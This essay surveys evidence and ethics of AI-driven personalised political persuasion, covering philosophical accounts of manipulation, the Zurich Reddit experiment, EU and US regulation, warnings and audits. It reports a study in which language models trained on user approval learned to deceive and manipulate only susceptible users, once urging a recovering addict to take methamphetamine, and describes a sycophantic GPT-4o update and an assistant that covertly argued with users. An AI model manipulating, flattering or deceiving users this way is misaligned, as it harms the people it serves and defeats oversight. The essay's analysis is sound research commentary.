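The low response rate also makes it impractical to test the chatbot by comparing everyone the campaign texts with a control group. If one voter in 100 has a conversation, and each conversation raises support by a generous 10 points, the average gain among everyone texted is 0.1 points. Detecting that would take nearly 4 million people in each group. The campaign could instead randomise only the people who reply, giving half of them the chatbot and the other half a short stock answer. A 10-point gain would then be detectable with about 400 people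 in each group. The campaign would still have to poll them afterwards, and a long conversation with a bot could change who answers the poll, as the home visits did in Wisconsin.

### Hard to deliver, or not yet tried?

One possible explanation for these results is that persuasive messages are hard to deliver. Many people never raise the subject with their chatbot, open the door to a volunteer or answer a text, and those who do receive a message often give it only part of their attention. The 2020 advertisements did reach people, but hundreds of them per person barely changed who voted, perhaps because voters in contested states were already seeing so many other messages.

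The other reading is that nobody has yet made a full attempt. Acronym's advertisements could not respond to viewers, and the biased assistant's arguments were only a sentence or two long. No field experiment has combined a model trained to persuade with long conversations and months of access to the same person. The potential audience is also growing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way conversations.

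The readings disagree most about what would happen if a company made its assistant push harder to persuade users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla expect users to notice and leave. In support, they gave people's opening messages to a version of the assistant instructed to be openly persuasive, and a model trained to predict users' preferences scored its replies 0.41 SD lower than the restrained version's. But that score only predicts which replies users would prefer. Someone who relies on an assistant for work might tolerate a good deal of politics before switching, and an experiment that pays people to stay can't measure how much.

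Pressure may also be unnecessary when users bring up politics themselves. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. Velez and his co-authors expect users who raise politics to be politically engaged and hard to persuade, though someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is presumably undecided.

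The first reading has better support for hidden steering in everyday conversations, because the researchers chose a favourable subject, created extra openings and still found almost nothing. There is too little field evidence to favour either reading for chatbots that campaign openly.

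## When is personalised persuasion manipulation?

The assistant in the eight-week experiment argued about basic income without telling users that it was trying to change their minds. It changed their views very little, and its arguments may have been sound. If manipulation means hiding what you are doing, the assistant manipulated users or at least tried to, but if it means misleading people, we would have to read the arguments to know. Philosophers are divided between similar definitions.

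### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. These may be passing moods, such as loneliness, or biases that nearly everybody shares. Covertness matters because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can allow for it, while those who don't know may act on another person's reasons and think the decision is their own. The paper therefore considers the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than the loss of money.

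This account has trouble explaining manipulation that people notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. A defender can reply that someone who notices a guilt trip can still weigh it up, so it is only a bad argument or a kind of pressure rather than manipulation.

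A second idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as it does in films, where a flashed message makes people buy a drink. Almost no real message works this way. But a broader definition that covers any influence other than rational argument includes far too much, such as dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulators cause people to reason badly.

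In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as trying to lead somebody away from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill fears that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs so that she'll be too anxious to stand up to him. Her fear may be reasonable, but it's irrelevant to the decision. Describing starving children vividly so that somebody gives their suffering its proper weight also works on the emotions, but it isn't manipulation.

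On Noggle's account, whether an influencer is leading someone astray depends on what the influencer believes. A racist who stirs up fears he sincerely believes are justified is therefore not manipulating anyone, though what he is doing may be worse. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account of manipulation, but rejects it.

### One householder, three messages

Suppose an energy company wants a householder to replace her gas boiler with a heat pump, and its software writes her one of three messages.

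- She has asked whether the pump would keep the neighbours awake. The message tells her how loud it is and how far from the fence to put it.
- The software infers from her late-night searches about redundancy pay that she is afraid of losing her job. The message warns her that one cold winter could ruin her family, although the company's own figures show that a heat pump would cost her about as much to run as the boiler.
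- The message contains the same facts as the company's generic letter, in a chattier tone that the software predicts she will like.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Leading astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers her doubt | No | No | No, if the company believes the answer |
| Plays on her anxiety | Yes | Only on the loose definition | Yes |
| Changes only the tone | Probably not | Only on the loose definition | No, unless meant to win undeserved trust |

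The anxious message doesn't bypass her reason, since she may well compare the costs after reading it. But like Jack, the company is using a worry about her job to settle a question that the worry doesn't bear on. If the heat pump would really save her £600 a year, Noggle's verdict changes, because money is now relevant and her worry deserves some weight. Susser and colleagues' verdict probably doesn't change, since she still doesn't know that the company noticed her fear and wrote the message to appeal to it. The two accounts disagree most about messages like this one, which are true and useful but chosen by secretly reading somebody's state of mind.

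The chatty message is mostly harmless. The recipient knows that companies choose how they write, though she doesn't know that this company picked the tone for her.

Even the answer about noise could mislead her if the company knew she would also need new radiators and didn't tell her. Noggle treats such deliberate omissions as manipulation, and gives the example of charity collectors who don't mention how much of the money goes on salaries and other overheads.

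### When nobody intended it

Perhaps nobody at the energy company ever thought of frightening her. The software may have tried a thousand messages and kept those that sold heat pumps. Noggle's test depends on what the influencer thinks she ought to feel, and software that ranks messages by sales has no beliefs about her feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. We could drop the requirement of intent, say that such software only does something like manipulation, or blame designers who took too little care. Michael Klenk suggests that manipulators are people who don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons. This fits a company that optimises only for sales quite well, but it would also cover many slogans written for everybody.

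In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Screening the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

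This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has more than a one in three chance of seeing no susceptible users. But language models played the users in the experiment, so it shows that training can produce this targeting but doesn't measure how often it happens to people.

A milder version of the problem soon reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update seems to have flattered people in general rather than singling out susceptible users.

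### Does a failed attempt count?

Most personalised persuasion barely works, so it matters whether an attempt has to succeed to count as manipulation. Noggle compares manipulation to lying. A liar has lied even if nobody believes them, and someone who tries to lead you astray has acted manipulatively even if you ignore them. Susser and colleagues hold that people have been manipulated only if the hidden influence affected their decision, but that a practice can be manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to have that effect.

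The evidence favours judging manipulation by the sender's conduct. If success were the only test, no recipient could establish from an experiment that a campaign had manipulated them, because experiments measure only average effects. Instructions, training data and internal messages may reveal what the sender knew, hid and intended.

Whether a failed attempt wrongs anybody depends on why manipulation is wrong. If the reason is harm, an advertisement you scroll past has done you almost none. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong at least partly because the manipulator treats people as machines to operate rather than as people to reason with, and a sender can do that even if the message fails. I think a failed attempt is still a wrong, but usually a small one. It is worse on a large scale, because a message that sways only one person in 1,000 will sway 10,000 in an audience of ten million.

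### The case for adapting to the listener

We normally think of adapting what we say to the listener as paying attention to them. A good maths teacher explains fractions with pizza to one child and with football scores to another. A doctor finds out what a patient is afraid of before recommending an operation, and a good canvasser raises different issues with different voters.

A generic message isn't neutral either. In the tram example, the best generic leaflet was about cost, which left 60% of opponents without an answer to their main worry. Chatbots that responded to the evidence people gave for their beliefs weakened belief in conspiracy theories and election fraud. Refusing on principle to tailor messages would mean giving up a promising way to correct false beliefs.

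A defender can add that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to say either that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die, and patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway carriage. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the fact that every message has some slant doesn't justify choosing the slant that works best on a person's weak point.

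The comparison with teachers is fair when the persuader shares the teacher's aims. A teacher adapts the explanation to the child while keeping the answer the same, and wants the child to be able to check it. The child also knows who is teaching and can ask questions. An energy company's chatbot can meet most of these conditions if it answers the householder's question honestly and says whom it works for. But the company earns money only if she buys, which gives her a reason to distrust the chatbot's advice.

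The defence is strongest for tailoring that answers the reasons people give, which is also the kind with the best evidence behind it. This tailoring doesn't need a secret profile or a detected weakness. The defence doesn't justify the other things personalised persuaders do, to which there are at least four separate objections.

### Data people never chose to share

The householder never told the company that she feared for her job. Its software inferred this from her searches without her seeing it, and can do the same to a million households. Everybody draws conclusions about strangers, and a canvasser who sees a wheelchair ramp may decide to talk about health care. But the householder can see the canvasser looking at the ramp, and a canvasser can't visit nearly as many homes.

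This objection applies even when the message isn't manipulative. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, and privacy is an obvious candidate. A company that learned of the householder's worry about noise by reading her private emails would wrong her even if it then answered it honestly.

Signals from the body are an extreme case, because people can't choose what their pupils reveal. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations in virtual reality with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had picked. In two of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size from sensors in the headset and was told to guess their state of mind, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. Participants had agreed to take part in the study but learned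 about this use of the sensors only after the second conversation.

In the first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with the signals than without them (95% range 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards its side in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without. They moved away from its side in six conversations in each condition, so the signals don't seem to have made backfiring more common, though the study was too small to rule that out.

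It isn't clear that the chatbot was more persuasive because it read people's bodily signals. Without the signals, it also lacked the instructions to guess and adapt. A better comparison would have given it the same instructions and somebody else's heart rate, the equivalent of a mismatched message. The chatbot also asked questions in fewer of its replies when it had the signals (68%, compared with 92%), and statements may sound more convincing than questions.

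The advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after people learned about the sensors, but those conversations always came last, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the change. One participant who knew about the sensors said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." So an influence can stay hidden, in the sense that concerns Susser and colleagues, even after people know it exists. The study also makes the message that changes only its tone look less harmless, because people can make allowances for a chatty letter much more easily than for a tone chosen to suit their pulse.

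### Different promises to different voters

If a candidate promises drivers more parking and cyclists less parking, and each group sees only its own message, nobody can point out the contradiction. This also wrongs people who never got a message, because they have to live with a result that depended on promises they couldn't challenge.

Campaigns reply that no voter wants to hear the whole manifesto. The Obama campaign found that free check-ups appealed to older women and contraceptive coverage to younger ones. Both were real parts of Obama's health policy, and a voter who saw leaflets on both would have found no conflict between them. Stressing different parts of one programme to different voters seems fine. A rough test is whether the candidate would mind if every version of the message appeared side by side in a newspaper.

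Chatbots make the test harder to apply. Campaign staff can read ten leaflets before posting them, but they are unlikely to read 30,000 chatbot conversations, so they may not know what promises those conversations contain.

### People who are easier to push

People who are desperate for money, company or approval are probably easier to pressure. An uplift model may therefore single them out, even though it isn't built to detect desperation. Suppose a lender tests a text offering cash tonight and trains a model on who takes out a loan because of it. Even when the model works as designed, the people it ranks highest may be the ones who can least afford the loan.

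Some advertisers may deliberately look for weakness. A Facebook strategy memo described finding moments when teenagers felt emotionally vulnerable so that advertisers could use those moments. The company denied doing this.

However, shielding vulnerable people from personalised messages would also cut them off from useful ones. Someone in debt may need to hear about free debt advice more than anyone else. Shielding them can also be insulting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that worries about manipulation can become an excuse to override the choices of people with less power.

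Both sides have a point, and data could help settle individual cases. A lender, for example, can check outcomes separately for the people its model ranked as most responsive, since an average over all customers would hide any difference. If these people repay the loan and borrow again by choice, they are probably willing customers. If they default or complain more often than other borrowers, they are probably people in trouble.

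### People the model leaves out

Harinen and colleagues advised climate campaigns to aim their advertisements at younger non-white people and avoid middle-aged white people. Leaving people out isn't manipulation on any of the three accounts, because it isn't an attempt to influence them. It may still be unfair. Because of their age and skin colour, the people left out miss information that others get, and they have no way to notice.

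The best reply is that nobody has a right to see an advertisement. Campaigns have limited money, and people don't benefit from a message that makes them more opposed to its cause. This would be a good reason if the harm were well established, but the evidence that these advertisements backfired on middle-aged or white people was weak.

Even a real backfire would poorly describe most people in the group. If the advertisements lowered belief in climate change by 8 points among people aged 55 to 64, up to 92 in every 100 of them might have been unaffected. A campaign that skipped the whole age group would be judging everyone in it by the advertisements' effect on a few.

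Exclusion also prolongs mistakes. A campaign that stops showing advertisements to a group stops learning how the group responds, so a chance result in one survey can determine who hears from the campaign for years. The campaign could avoid this by still sending the message to a small random share of the people it would exclude based on its model. It could also try another message on them before excluding them.

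How much this objection matters depends on the sender. A shop can ignore whomever it likes, within the law, but a health service would be failing in its duty if it stopped sending vaccine information to people who seemed likely to react badly to the message. A climate campaign falls somewhere in between.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In late April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly experimented on its users. Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even in part, they award it a "delta".

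Between November 2024 and March 2025, accounts run by the researchers posted comments written by language models, 1,783 of them according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

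A preliminary summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained to imitate comments that had won deltas. In every case, the software wrote 16 replies and another model chose the best.

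| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Imitating successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Profiling people made no detectable difference. Personalised and generic replies differed by one point, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the three groups were about the same size, so profiling could have modestly helped or hurt.

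The much larger gap between AI and human comments is less reliable than it looks. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, and the human figure includes every direct reply, even low-effort ones. They commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. The deltas may also be partly due to the invented life stories. A made-up account of being raped can be more persuasive than an honest argument, but its success is weak evidence that AI argues well.

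The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that revealing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators objected that the researchers hadn't asked them, although they had often helped others who did. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they can't trust that they are talking to a person. That would also harm members who never read any of the comments.

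The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging", Swissinfo reports. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers had approval for arguments based on values, but switched to replies based on guesses about the person without seeking new approval.

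When the moderators complained, the university at first said suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, prepared legal demands against the researchers, who then decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

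The experiment was manipulative by Noggle's standard and by that of Susser and colleagues. "I am a black man" was a lie meant to give an argument unearned weight, and the experiment depended on nobody knowing about it. Members of the forum had asked for arguments against their views, so some persuasion was welcome, but they hadn't asked for made-up personal testimony. The lies would have been just as wrong in a generic reply. Personalisation added a separate wrong by profiling people from their old posts, with no measurable gain.

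Secrecy on that scale wasn't necessary either. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also hid their assistant's purpose, but everyone who used it had signed a form saying they might come across persuasive information. Volunteers who have read such a form may behave differently from people on a real forum, which is a drawback for the research. But the Zurich study avoided that drawback by experimenting on people who had never agreed to take part.

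## Do rules, labels and warnings protect people?

The European Union now limits how political advertisers use personal data, but its rules are poorly suited to private conversations with chatbots. The United States has no comparable limits. Short warnings can make people harder to persuade, but no experiment seems to have shown that they do so without also making good arguments less persuasive.

### The EU's rules on political advertisements

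The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers messages from parties, candidates and other political actors, as well as other paid or organised messages designed to influence a vote or a new law. It took full effect on 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Anyone who uses personal data to decide who sees such a message online has to meet three conditions:

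1. They collected the data from the person directly.
2. The person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. They don't profile people using sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health.

Guesses count as sensitive data too. If a political party uses people's shopping habits to sort them into likely left-wingers and right-wingers, it breaks the third condition, even if the guesses are wrong and even if the people consented. Online, this rules out support scores like the ones American campaigns compute. Cambridge Analytica's method would also fail the first two conditions, because Kogan's app took most of its data from the friends of the people who used it.

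The same conditions apply to excluding people, so they cover uplift models used to skip anyone likely to react badly, as well as software that picks which ready-made advertisement to show each user. The preamble suggests that platforms could limit advertisers to combining five categories of data. This cap might make little difference to campaigns, since Tappin and colleagues found no benefit from using more than one characteristic at a time.

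The regulation has less effect on how advertisements are written. If voters have agreed to let a party use their ages and hobbies, the regulation doesn't restrict what a language model writes with that information. Advertisers must disclose whether AI helped to target or deliver an advertisement, but the regulation doesn't require them to say whether AI wrote it. The limits on data also apply only online, so a party can still use a model to choose which doors its canvassers knock on, subject to general privacy law.

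Political advertisements, online or on paper, also need a label naming the sponsor and stating whether the advertisement is targeted. A fuller notice gives the cost and, for targeted advertisements, the groups targeted and the kinds of data used.

### How the platforms responded

Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025. It blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google announced a similar withdrawal in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, arguing that the EU law's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably and that nobody had dependable data on every local election in 27 countries. Both companies earn money from personalised advertising, so they had reason to dislike the law whatever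 its practical difficulties.

Smaller firms seem to have reacted similarly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, held an online meeting about the rules in March 2026. According to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), participants said that many platforms and publishers had cut back or stopped political advertising because that was the easiest way to comply. Some warned that voters would hear less about local elections. Liberties' *Google’s Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online*, a joint statement by civil society groups, makes the same complaint about Google.

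These withdrawals removed far more persuasive advertising than a ban on tailoring would have, because they also took generic advertisements off Meta's platforms, and those often persuade about as well as tailored ones. A campaign like New Climate Voices, which ran partly on Facebook, would probably count as social issue advertising and so could no longer run there in the EU. Candidates can still publish unpaid posts, and Meta's software still selects which posts each user sees.

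The European Commission launched a pilot of a public archive of online political advertisements on 12 October 2026. The archive is meant to show who paid for each advertisement and whether the sender used personal data. Journalists could use it to compare what a party promised drivers with what it promised cyclists, but two of the biggest sellers of online advertising have stopped selling the political advertisements it would cover.

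### Does a private conversation count as advertising?

Whether the regulation applies depends on who runs the chatbot and why. It probably doesn't apply when somebody asks an ordinary assistant about tax policy, because nobody has paid for the answer or designed it to win votes.

If an AI company instead secretly instructed its assistant to favour one candidate, the limits on personal data could apply, because the definition of political advertising includes "in-house activities". The general labelling duty would not apply, because it covers only advertising services.

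A party that built its own chatbot to text voters would be in much the same position. If it paid a technology company to do this, as some American campaigns did in 2026, the messages would probably need labels. The European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) treats paid preparation of political messages as an advertising service, even if someone else publishes them.

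The law is less clear about what such a chatbot may do with a voter's replies. A voter who tells it that she opposes new housing because of parking has revealed a political opinion. Under a strict reading of the law, using that opinion to choose the next argument might count as profiling with sensitive data, which her consent can't make lawful. Yet responding to people's own reasons is the easiest kind of tailoring to defend, and human canvassers do it routinely. Under a looser reading, a party could build detailed political profiles of voters as long as it did so through chats with them. The EDPB is drafting guidelines, and participants at its meeting repeatedly said they couldn't tell permissible personalisation from prohibited profiling.

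### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is a separate law about AI systems in general. Its ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a violation has to meet four conditions at once:

- Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
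- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply to all three jobs a model does, but personalising a message isn't enough by itself to break it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

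According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), under the Commission's draft guidelines the ban can apply even if no human intended to deceive anyone. The energy company from the heat pump example therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that its software had learned on its own to frighten customers.

The harm condition is a bigger obstacle. Freshfields, another law firm, says significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A householder who borrows £10,000 in a panic to buy a heat pump may well have suffered such harm. The assistant that secretly argued about basic income was meant to change people's minds, but it is hard to name a significant harm to a user who came to like the idea slightly more.

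Political persuasion will often escape the ban because the harm from one swayed vote is spread thinly over a whole country. A regulator could argue that the law also covers harm to groups, and the preamble reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes harms that build up over time. But someone would still have to show that an election result, or a slow drift in opinion, was the kind of harm the law means.

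It is also hard to prove that the system changed a particular person's decision, though an experiment can show that it changed some people's decisions. Regulators can look for instructions that show an intent to distort behaviour, because the ban covers the intent as well as the effect.

The AI Act also classes systems meant to influence how people vote, which can include political chatbots, as "high-risk". That brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Act exempts tools that only help to organise a campaign and whose output voters never see, which may include a model that ranks homes for canvassers to visit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

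Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have also required companies to design chatbots that tell users they are talking to an AI (Cyprus Mail, *AI providers face new EU transparency rules*, 2026). This stops a chatbot from posing as a trauma counsellor, as the Zurich researchers' accounts did on Reddit. It probably does little to reduce persuasion, since the openly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week experiment still changed people's opinions.

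### American law and company policies

No US federal law requires campaigns to get consent before they combine voter files with purchased data and score people by their likely politics. Federal election law mainly requires disclosure of who paid for political advertisements. Tighter limits would be hard to defend in court because the First Amendment protects political speech especially strongly.

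The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but its case against Cambridge Analytica concerned false promises about data collection, not whether the advertising manipulated voters. Many states have laws about AI-made fakes of candidates, but these don't restrict a true message written to suit one reader.

| Rule | Choosing recipients | Choosing a ready-made message | Writing or adapting a message |
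|---|---|---|---|
| EU advertising regulation | Limits use of personal data online | Limits use of personal data online | Unclear for chatbots |
| AI Act manipulation ban | Only with manipulation and significant harm | Only with manipulation and significant harm | Only with manipulation and significant harm |
| AI Act high-risk duties (delayed) | Mostly exempt | If meant to influence votes | If meant to influence votes |
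| AI Act chatbot disclosure | No | No | In conversations |
| US federal law | No general limit | No general limit | Sponsor's name on paid advertisements |

AI companies also set their own rules. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 allowed political discussion but banned using its models to target voters. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying. Companies have differed more over how to assess the danger. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks when testing new models, preferring to address it through usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

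A usage policy works only if the developer can see what its customers are doing. A campaign that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can write to voters without the developer knowing.

### Labels and warnings about targeting

A label can tell people why they are seeing an advertisement. Researchers have found that advertisements work less well when people learn that the advertiser used data from outside the platform or inferred things about them. But people are reacting to the use of their data, not to the argument. A label would make an honest message about debt advice less persuasive if it revealed that the sender had inferred the reader was in debt, while it might not weaken a misleading message sent to everybody over 50.

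*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which people saw a warning with political advertisements tailored to their personality. Even with the warning, the tailored advertisements were more persuasive than those not tailored to the viewer.

This measures only the gap in effect between messages that fit the reader and messages that don't, so a warning that weakened both equally would leave the gap unchanged. The studies compared advertisements by how well they fitted the reader, not by whether they were sound, so they also can't show whether people gave up bad arguments and kept good ones.

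The result is discouraging for the EU's labels, which rest partly on the idea that people choose better when they know how they were targeted. One speaker at the EDPB meeting made a similar point, citing internal research in which transparency did not undo the effects of microtargeting.

### A short lesson about AI

A different kind of warning has worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, that somebody can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side.

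In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's first answer, or took a random side if that answer was near the middle. Some people in the second experiment also learned in advance which side it would argue.

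| Warning | Effect on opinion change (points out of 100) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General, housing policy | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| General, 15 questions | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| General plus the chatbot's side, 15 questions | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Knowing the chatbot's side added no detectable protection. More people dropped out after that version of the warning (11.6%) than in the control group (7.9%), but leaving them out of the analysis barely changed the overall result.

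Orchinik and Rand conclude that the warnings cut persuasion by about half (48%, with a range of 37% to 60%). They calculated the percentage reduction for each of 32 comparisons and pooled the results. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who saw no warning.

The warning did protect people, but regression to the mean makes it uncertain by how much. The chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, so some of the 8.4 points would have appeared even if it had persuaded nobody. A warning can't reduce that part, so it may have prevented a larger share of the real persuasion than either percentage suggests.

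This warning may have worked when the one about microtargeting didn't because learning that a chatbot may be hiding the other side gives you a reason to doubt it, whereas learning that an advertisement suits your personality gives you no particular reason to. The studies also measured different effects. Carrella and colleagues measured the extra persuasion from tailoring, which is often small to begin with, while Orchinik and Rand measured the total persuasive effect of a conversation.

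### Do warnings weaken good arguments too?

Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, and take this as a sign that the warning's effect was at least partly specific to political persuasion. But people can still trust AI for recipes and computer code while dismissing a sound political argument. The warning's effect also didn't vary detectably across the 32 comparisons, which included both factual and emotional appeals. So there is no sign that it weakened factual appeals any less than emotional ones, though factual appeals aren't always accurate.

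To settle this, an experiment has to vary the quality of the arguments. Suppose a sound argument and a misleading one each move opinion by 8 points, and researchers test two warnings.

| Argument | No warning | Warning that makes people doubt everything | Warning that helps people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Misleading | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The warning that makes people doubt everything reduces average persuasion more than the other warning does, but it protects people less well. A study that reported only the average would therefore recommend the less protective warning.

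Warnings could do considerable harm where a chatbot's persuasion is helpful, such as when it weakens belief in conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand note that their warning might work differently on such beliefs and call for tests on helpful persuasion. Their participants also read the warning just before a single conversation, and people who saw it every day might soon stop reading it.

### Checking chatbots from outside

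Journalists, researchers and regulators can check a chatbot without relying on users to notice problems, by asking it hundreds of political questions and scoring its answers for accuracy and bias. This works well if everyone gets roughly the same answers. But if the chatbot adapts to each user, an auditor with a new account sees only the answers it gives new users.

Averaging can also hide the problem. The basic-income assistant argued against each user's view. If an auditor had tested it with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the average answer could have looked balanced even though every user was getting one side. The assistant also argued only when the conversation gave it a natural opening, so an auditor who asked it about cooking or code would probably have found nothing.

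A better audit would compare the answers given to pairs of accounts that have long histories and differ in only one respect, such as political party. This soon requires many accounts, because ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 kinds of user. Real users could donate their conversations instead, but people willing to share private chats may not be typical.

Auditors who find that users got different answers would also need to check whether those answers contradict each other or leave out facts that other users were given, because different answers alone don't establish manipulation.

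Auditors could do some of this much more easily if they had access to a company's instructions. Reading the basic-income assistant's instructions would have revealed what thousands of test questions might miss. But the models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on user approval learned to single out susceptible people without being told to, so auditors would also have to test how a model treats people who seem easy to manipulate.
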